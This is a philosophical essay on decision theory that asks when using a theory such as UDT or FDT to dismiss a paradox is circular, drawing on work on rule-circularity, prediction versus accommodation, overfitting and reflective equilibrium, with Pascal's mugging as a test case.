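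The two main cases for FDT support his view. An agent who chooses her policy before any letter arrives, and evaluates it by conditional probability, reaches the same verdicts as FDT without imagining that a function returns something it doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma against her copy, she cooperates because, given that she does, her copy almost certainly does too. In XOR blackmail, her policy is no evidence about termites, so she compares an expected loss of $100,000 if she refuses with $100,900 if she pays, as the FDT agent does, and refuses. These verdicts therefore don't support FDT over an evidential version of UDT.

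Conditional probabilities may even do better than FDT when the twin is an imperfect copy. Setting the output of one function fixes what an exact copy does, but its implications for a merely similar program are unclear. Levinstein and Soares leave the notion of similarity to future work. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that FDT fails to cooperate in a realistic version of the case and that the evidential approach is preferable there.

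*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* supports conditionals with a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones. It acknowledges a serious problem, Troll Bridge, which is a logical analogue of the smoking lesion in which EDT agents behave foolishly. To solve it, the paper proposes keeping the two expectations equal in every real situation and letting them differ in some hypothetical ones. None of this changes the verdict in the bomb case, because an agent who chooses her policy in advance by conditional probabilities also takes Left.

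## How to tell a circular dismissal from a sound one

A supporter of UDT can't use it to dismiss quantum suicide unless she already counts the branches where the agent is dead. Nor can one-boxers refute CDT by pointing to their winnings, unless they already measure success as EDT does. But the tickle defense answers the ordinary smoking lesion with a claim about what the agent can feel, which a causal decision theorist can accept. Philosophers of logic and science have studied the difference between circular and non-circular arguments for longer than decision theorists have, and some of their distinctions apply to decision theory.

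### Circular premises and circular rules

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Richard Braithwaite (1953) distinguished two kinds of circularity. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is one of its premises. For example, someone might accept a decision theory because it lets agents ignore quantum immortality, then cite the theory to show that they may ignore it. An argument is *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The usual example is the argument that induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, will probably go on working because it has mostly worked so far. No premise states that induction is reliable, but the step from past to future is itself an induction.

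Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, objects that premise-circular arguments assume what they are supposed to establish, and that anyone could use the same method to prove anything. Rule-circular arguments are harder to condemn, because every argument for a basic rule of logic, such as inferring q from p and "if p, then q", will use that rule. Banning them would therefore leave basic logic with no justification. William Alston thought that perception and memory are in the same position, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* also reports the worry that such arguments make knowledge too easy.

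Without some restriction, rule-circular arguments make it too easy to justify a rule. One of Boghossian's examples is a rule that permits inferring "all snow is white" from any statement. If we assume a statement P, it follows by the rule that all snow is white. So if P is true, all snow is white, and the rule seems never to lead from truth to falsehood. Similarly, a person who always expects the future to differ from the past can admit that her method has mostly failed, and use the same method to conclude that it will succeed next time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that rule-circular support is acceptable only where we have no specific reason to doubt the rule, and her record of failure is such a reason.

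Decision theorists argue in a rule-circular way when they judge a theory by its own rule. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more when people choose for themselves, and two-boxers win more when a coin toss chooses for them. EDT's supporters judge by the first result and CDT's supporters by the second. Each theory passes the test based on its own rule, so passing is no evidence for one over the other.

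Failing a test of self-support would be more informative than passing it, because, as Boghossian points out, not every rule can support itself. Yudkowsky and Soares set such a test when they ask that a correct theory endorse its own use. CDT fails it, at least for people who think a rational agent shouldn't have to bind herself before she meets Newcomb's predictor. But the test gives no reason to prefer one of two theories that both pass.

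People have always counted the outcomes in which they die. A believer in quantum immortality has a specific reason to doubt this rule, which is that many worlds guarantees a survivor. I think the presumption in favor of rules we have no reason to doubt puts the burden of argument on her, but we can't use it to show that her argument about quantum suicide fails.

### Fitting known cases and predicting new ones

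Suppose someone offers a theory to explain a fact, and the fact is her only reason to believe the theory. Karl Popper suspected that this reasoning is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) replies that it isn't, because the fact is evidence for the theory, while the theory only explains the fact. The reasoning would be circular if she also used the theory as evidence for the fact.

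A supporter of FDT may cite the judgment that one should cooperate with a twin as evidence for FDT, and use FDT to explain why cooperating is right. But she reasons in a circle if she then cites FDT to dismiss the view that one should defect.

So building a theory around a verdict isn't circular in itself, but it may still weaken the support that the verdict gives the theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if its author designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. On this definition, a hypothesis can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but general relativity still counts as predicting it because he seemingly didn't use it to build the theory.

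A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why predictions impress people more than accounts of results already known. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, the last of them heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same claims about all 100 tosses, yet most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so the second person very probably has a method.

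Data can support a hypothesis that was designed to fit them. Some philosophers have concluded that only predictions count as support, which would mean that CDT gets no support from Newcomb's problem, and UDT none from the list of ten problems it was a response to. But Dellsén shows that this view has absurd results. Suppose a hypothesis has correctly predicted a hundred findings, and scientists then adjust it to fit one more. Because they designed the new version to fit all 101, the view implies that it has no support, while the old version, which fits fewer facts, is still supported by the hundred it predicted. Colin Howson gave a simpler counterexample. Someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, returning each one, finds that 300 are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data support her hypothesis very well, even though she built it from them.

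In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the people using it fail to guard against overfitting, which is fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits their errors. On their view, a theory's origin in a paradox is a reason to check how its author fitted it to the case, but the check may turn up nothing wrong.

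Another reason to prefer predictions, which Dellsén attributes to Marc Lange, is that a hypothesis built to fit the data is more likely to be an arbitrary conjunction of claims. For example, someone might combine UDT with the claim that branches she isn't in still matter. UDT's good advice about coins and predictors supports not updating, but it doesn't support the added claim, which is what rules out the deadly lottery.

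Prediction also works differently in philosophy because someone has to judge whether a theory's recommendation in a new case is good, whereas a scientist can measure the result of an experiment. The judges usually know which theory their answer will help. Dellsén argues that accommodated data have an advantage here, because nobody can have faked them to suit a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a verdict on the twins reached before FDT existed can't reflect loyalty to FDT, but a supporter's verdict on the bomb might.

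### Overfitting to verdicts

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x, and a scientist measures y at 0, 1, 2 and 3. She gets 0, 1, 2 and, by mistake, 4. A cubic curve passes exactly through all four points:

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6.

At x = 6, the cubic gives 26, when the right answer is 6. The best-fitting straight line misses all four points slightly and gives 7.6. The cubic does worse because it has enough adjustable numbers to fit the mistake exactly.

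In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson argues that philosophers often err by rejecting a theory as soon as it conflicts with an accepted verdict on a thought experiment, then adding a clause to fix the problem. This would be reasonable if all the verdicts were correct. But suppose a field has forty standard cases, and each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all forty are right is then 0.95^40, or about 13%, so a theory that fits all of them probably fits at least one mistaken verdict.

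Taking more care over each case won't help much if the mistakes come from mental shortcuts that everyone shares. Mizrahi cites studies in which judgments about cases vary between cultures. Williamson reports that in more recent and better controlled studies, lay people mostly agree with philosophers. Even if he is right, agreement doesn't make a verdict true, just as repeating an experiment doesn't correct a flaw in its design. Williamson recommends continuing to use thought experiments but preferring theories with few adjustable parts, because they are harder to adjust to fit a bad verdict, which makes the error easier to notice.

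*Biting Bullets*, an essay on Williamson's book, shows how making a model more flexible can make it less informative. In the standard model of belief, an agent who learns that a die has landed on a prime number gives 2, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. To represent someone who isn't sure which numbers are prime, a theorist can double the six possibilities to twelve, so that each number is prime in one version and not in the other. Learning that the die landed on a prime then implies nothing about which number came up, and the theorist has to stipulate the answer.

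Without a rule for logical counterfactuals, FDT is similarly flexible, because a supporter can decide case by case what depends on the agent's algorithm. But in the bomb case, FDT's supporters accept advice that most people find appalling, which suggests that they haven't simply fitted the theory to their intuitions.

Counting a theory's adjustable parts is harder in philosophy than in curve-fitting, and Williamson admits that it isn't exact even in curve-fitting. A wave with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any set of points if its peaks are close enough together, but few scientists would prefer it to a cubic, which has four. Rigid theories can also be useless. One reader of *Biting Bullets* complained that a theory on which a precise answer exists but nobody can know it is no more helpful than a theory that fits everything.

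Dismissing every awkward verdict as an error, though, is too easy a way to defend a favorite theory. Williamson asks anyone who does this to name the mental shortcut responsible, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares name a shortcut for Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes in their remark about vivid money and vivid death, but they offer it only as a suspicion. There is better support for the claim that people believe in quantum immortality because they imagine a single path through the branches. It explains why Szegedy's game loses its appeal when the players use a digit of pi instead of a quantum event.

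### Four questions

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask of anyone who uses a decision theory to dismiss a paradox.

1. Does the theory's support survive if we delete the disputed verdict?
2. Did someone set a free parameter to give that verdict?
3. Does the theory do well on cases that its authors didn't use to build it?
4. Would someone who accepts the paradox accept the theory's premises?

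To answer question 1, we have to exclude every verdict that a believer in the paradox would dispute on the same grounds. For UDT, this rules out Sleeping Beauty and several other problems along with quantum immortality, but not counterfactual mugging. The remaining verdicts also have to support the part of the theory used to dismiss the paradox. Counterfactual mugging supports choosing a policy in advance, but it has no bearing on how much an agent should care about branches that don't contain her.

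A free parameter isn't a defect if something other than the disputed verdict determines its value. Dai left the agent's utility function as a free parameter in UDT, so question 2 applies to whoever supplies the values that make an agent refuse the deadly lottery, not to Dai.

UDT's record on later cases is mixed. Conitzer published the colored rooms case six years after Dai's post, and an agent who doesn't update avoids the loss in it. MacAskill published the bomb case ten years after the post, and on the usual reading an updateless agent chooses to burn. Someone who thinks the judgments about both cases are reliable has to count one success and one serious failure for UDT.

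Anyone who keeps a view must reject at least one premise of any valid argument against it, so rejecting a premise doesn't show that the argument is circular. The answer to question 4 depends on whether the person has a reason to reject the premise other than the conclusion it helps support. The table applies this test to earlier arguments.

| Dismissal | What it takes for granted | Would the other side grant it? |
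|---|---|---|
| UDT against quantum suicide | Branches where the agent is dead count in her utility | No, because this is what she disputes |
| Wallace's axioms against a gamble with instant death | Any reward is available in any branch | No, because she can't receive anything where she is dead |
| Wallace's axioms against a gamble with delayed death | An agent shouldn't plan against successors who will resist | Probably, if she accepts it when nobody dies |
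| Armstrong's theory against the doomsday argument | Agents should start from an outsider's probabilities | Not without a further argument |
| One-boxers' winnings against CDT | An agent can take credit for money she didn't cause to be there | No |
| The tickle defense against the smoking lesion | The agent can feel her craving | Often, because it is a claim about the story |

The two rows on Wallace show that the same axioms can be fair against one form of a paradox and circular against another.

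### Can a verdict justify a theory?

All four questions assume that undisputed verdicts are evidence. Many philosophers defend this assumption by appeal to *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Nelson Goodman described logic this way, saying that a rule of inference is acceptable if it codifies the inferences we accept, and an inference is acceptable if it conforms to the rules we accept. He called this circle "virtuous". John Stuart Mill had earlier made a similar claim about induction, that particular generalizations support the principle that nature is uniform, which then makes each of them more certain.

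A decision theorist using this method might start with the judgments that one should cooperate with a twin and shouldn't touch the bomb, and the principle that one should act as one would have committed to act. She can't keep all three unchanged, so she revises whichever she finds least credible. Verdicts and the principles they fit get some of their support from each other. The method allows this circularity, but using it with only one theory and one paradox would be a poor use of it, because no other judgment or principle could expose a mistake.

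In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni rejects the method. He imagines a friend who has played a new dice game at a casino because playing seemed intuitive. The rules were too complicated for him to work out the odds, so he gave the winning outcomes a higher probability because he felt that he should play. In a better version, the game costs $1 and pays $3 if a six-sided die lands on an even number. The friend sees no reason to favor any side of the die, so he calculates an expected gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and plays. Here the probabilities support his choice, whereas in the first version he adjusted them to fit it.

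According to DiGiovanni, a verdict that one should choose an option is only a claim that there are decisive reasons for choosing it. If those reasons exist, they justify the choice, and the feeling that they exist adds no further justification. A verdict can still help people find reasons. For example, the judgment that one should cooperate with a twin led philosophers to ask whether news about an outcome matters, and whether an agent can in some sense control her copies. They still have to assess those ideas on their own merits. DiGiovanni doesn't object to going back and forth between principles and cases to discover reasons, though he would rather not call this reflective equilibrium.

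He denies only that a bottom-line verdict can be a reason. A reason can still concern a single situation, as "My twin is certain to do whatever I do" does. He also doesn't need to show that every reason rests on a deeper one, since reasons may support one another, or some may be compelling without further support.

The strongest resistance comes from people who think they recognize good reasons before they can state them. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill without being able to explain how she knows. Perhaps the intuition about twins is similar, and after another fifty years of work someone will put the reason into words. The verdict would then be evidence that a justification exists, though not the justification itself.

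DiGiovanni agrees that an intuition can be evidence in this way if it is reliable, but he doubts that verdicts in decision theory are reliable. Doctors can check their intuitions because they find out whether their patients were ill. Philosophers get quick feedback when the reason behind an intuition is easy to put into words, because they soon find it, but they get little when the reason takes years to state, and he can't think of many examples of that. He would change his mind if careful studies showed that people's intuitions predicted reasons they discovered later, but he hasn't seen such a record. Until someone produces one, he thinks the burden of proof falls on those who treat a strong verdict as strong evidence.

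This is a good answer to someone who has thought about a case for years and can offer only the verdict. DiGiovanni's treatment of intuitions about reasons is less clearly right. He says it makes no sense to ask whether they are reliable, because they express what a person finds compelling and don't predict anything. But principles that people find compelling can need correction too. The student who reasons that she does better without studying, whether she passes or fails, is following a very attractive principle, and we notice her mistake because we judge that she should study. DiGiovanni can reply that we correct her by citing a reason, that studying raises her chance of passing. He seems right about that example, but it also shows that a principle's appeal is no more reliable than a verdict's until someone has tested the principle on cases.

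If we follow DiGiovanni, we have to delete all the verdicts, not just the disputed one, but some arguments survive this. Joe Carlsmith, for example, argues that if physics fixes both the past and the future, it is no stranger for an agent to think she makes a difference to the past than to think she makes a difference to the future, which makes EDT's interest in news less objectionable. Wolfgang Spohn holds that someone deliberating in front of Newcomb's boxes is discovering a decision she had already made. That earlier decision influenced the predictor, so even CDT recommends taking one box. Spohn concedes that it sounds odd to say someone has already decided a matter she has never considered. Both arguments need defending, but a two-boxer can consider them without first agreeing on how many boxes to take.

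### If no decision theory is correct

One reader objected that reflective equilibrium seems to imply that no single theory is correct, because people start from different intuitions and might end up with different theories. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* accepts that conclusion for other reasons. It compares disputes between EDT and CDT to disputes about the best programming language and contrasts them with disputes about the chemical structure of benzene.

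The essay lists eight things that "theory X is better than theory Y" could mean. One is that an agent would do better by following X's advice if a miracle overrode her nature at the moment of choice. In that sense two-boxing wins, because the predictor couldn't have foreseen the miracle. Another is that people who in fact act as X advises end up better off, and in that sense one-boxing wins. A third is that programmers who build agents to follow X get better results. The essay uses an invented theory, Floating Decision Theory, to show that we can't just imagine any choice we like and compare the outcomes. This theory advises someone falling past the fifth floor of a skyscraper to float to the ground.

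A reader replied that people before modern chemistry might also have thought, wrongly, that there was no best way to classify materials. Decision theory has made progress too, so better concepts may follow. Another reader answered that chemists could judge their concepts by the materials those concepts helped them make, whereas decision theorists arguing about rationality often have no such purpose in mind.

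If anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct, so most dismissals would fail. For example, "UDT is correct, so you can ignore this paradox" would be false however strong the case for UDT. A more modest argument could survive, such as "an agent built for this purpose should ignore the paradox", but the four questions would still apply to it. The argument would still be circular if someone chose the purpose to make the paradox harmless.

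### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a useful check on the method because it doesn't involve copies, predictors or branches. In DiGiovanni's version, a stranger proves beyond doubt that everything he says is true. He knows that you are about to give $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. If you give it to him instead, he will roll a trillion-sided die, and if it lands on seven, he will turn the accessible universe into a utopia. Most people feel strongly that they should refuse.

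Let the value of the donation be 1, equivalent to saving one life, and let U be the value of the utopia on the same scale. Paying has an expected value of U/10^12, so it is better than donating if U is more than a trillion. Someone who adds up lives and expects the utopia to contain 10^20 good ones values the offer at 10^8, or a hundred million lives. She could cap her utility function so that no outcome is worth more than 10^11. The offer would then be worth at most a tenth of a life, and she would refuse it.

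If her only reason for the cap is that it lets her refuse, she has set a free parameter to get that verdict. Suppose the die has a billion sides instead. The same cap now makes the offer worth up to 100 lives, so she pays. If that also feels wrong, she can lower the cap to 10^8, and the offer is again worth a tenth of a life. But that cap implies that once a hundred million people are saved, saving a billion more adds nothing. She probably doesn't believe this, and she wouldn't have said it without the mugger's offer.

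There are better arguments for a cap. DiGiovanni cites Russell and Isaacs (2021), who argue that maximizing expected utility without a cap violates a form of the sure-thing principle. In its simplest form, this principle says that if an agent would prefer A to B whatever the answer to some question, she should prefer A to B before she knows the answer.

A standard gamble shows how the conflict can arise. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the prize is worth 2^n. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible n adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Suppose X and Y are two separate gambles of this kind. Y always pays a finite amount, and an agent with unbounded utility would rather have X than any finite amount. The sure-thing principle, applied to all of Y's infinitely many possible results, then implies that she should prefer X to Y.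 The same reasoning implies that she should prefer Y to X, which contradicts the first preference.

This argument doesn't mention a mugger, and someone inclined to pay him could accept its premises. It isn't conclusive, since she might accept the principle only for questions with finitely many answers. It also doesn't determine the size of the bound. A cap of 10^30 satisfies the principle but still allows the offer to be worth up to 10^18 lives. To justify refusing, she needs a reason to think that the utopia isn't a trillion times better than saving a life. She could look for one by considering the value of lives and utopias, without thinking about muggers.

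Orthodox decision theorists reply that an agent's utilities are defined by her preferences among gambles, so her refusal is part of what makes her utility function bounded, and nobody has adjusted anything. DiGiovanni thinks this counts against the orthodox definition, because utilities should represent how much the agent values the outcomes. Even if the definition is right, the bound only describes her refusal, so it can't be her reason for refusing.

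In more realistic cases, DiGiovanni thinks there are plausibly good reasons not to pay, partly because paying actual muggers would create bad incentives. If he didn't accept those reasons, he might still keep his money, but he says he would have to admit that keeping it was irrational.

### What each kind of evidence presupposes

The same evidence can be fair against one opponent and circular against another. For instance, DiGiovanni suspects that his argument about verdicts also undermines most Dutch books. A Dutch book exposes a bad pattern across several choices, but it doesn't show why preferring one option to another is wrong in any one of them. Someone who agrees with him can therefore dismiss a sure loss that would trouble a believer in dynamic consistency. This is why the table names the opponent as well as the theory.

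| Evidence | What it presupposes | Where it can be used without begging the question |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | The judgment tracks good reasons, and the case is fully described | Against a theory whose supporters share the judgment, as some supporters of CDT may when its follower turns down the $1 coin in Death in Damascus |
| Winnings | Both sides agree on which gains a choice can take credit for | Against any theory that does worse when nothing outside the agent's control correlates with her choice; EDT and CDT both pass |
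| Sure-loss arguments | Choices at different times should form a good plan, and the agent cares about all the money | Against EDT combined with SIA, or CDT combined with a halfer's credence, if the supporter accepts dynamic consistency |
| Axioms | Each axiom is plausible apart from the result, and the case meets the background conditions | Against a quantum gambler whose losing successors live long enough to object, or one who treats a prize in any branch as certain |
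| Conceptual arguments | Both sides share some idea of what it is to choose | Against FDT, if its picture of the agent as an algorithm has no support beyond the verdict on twins |
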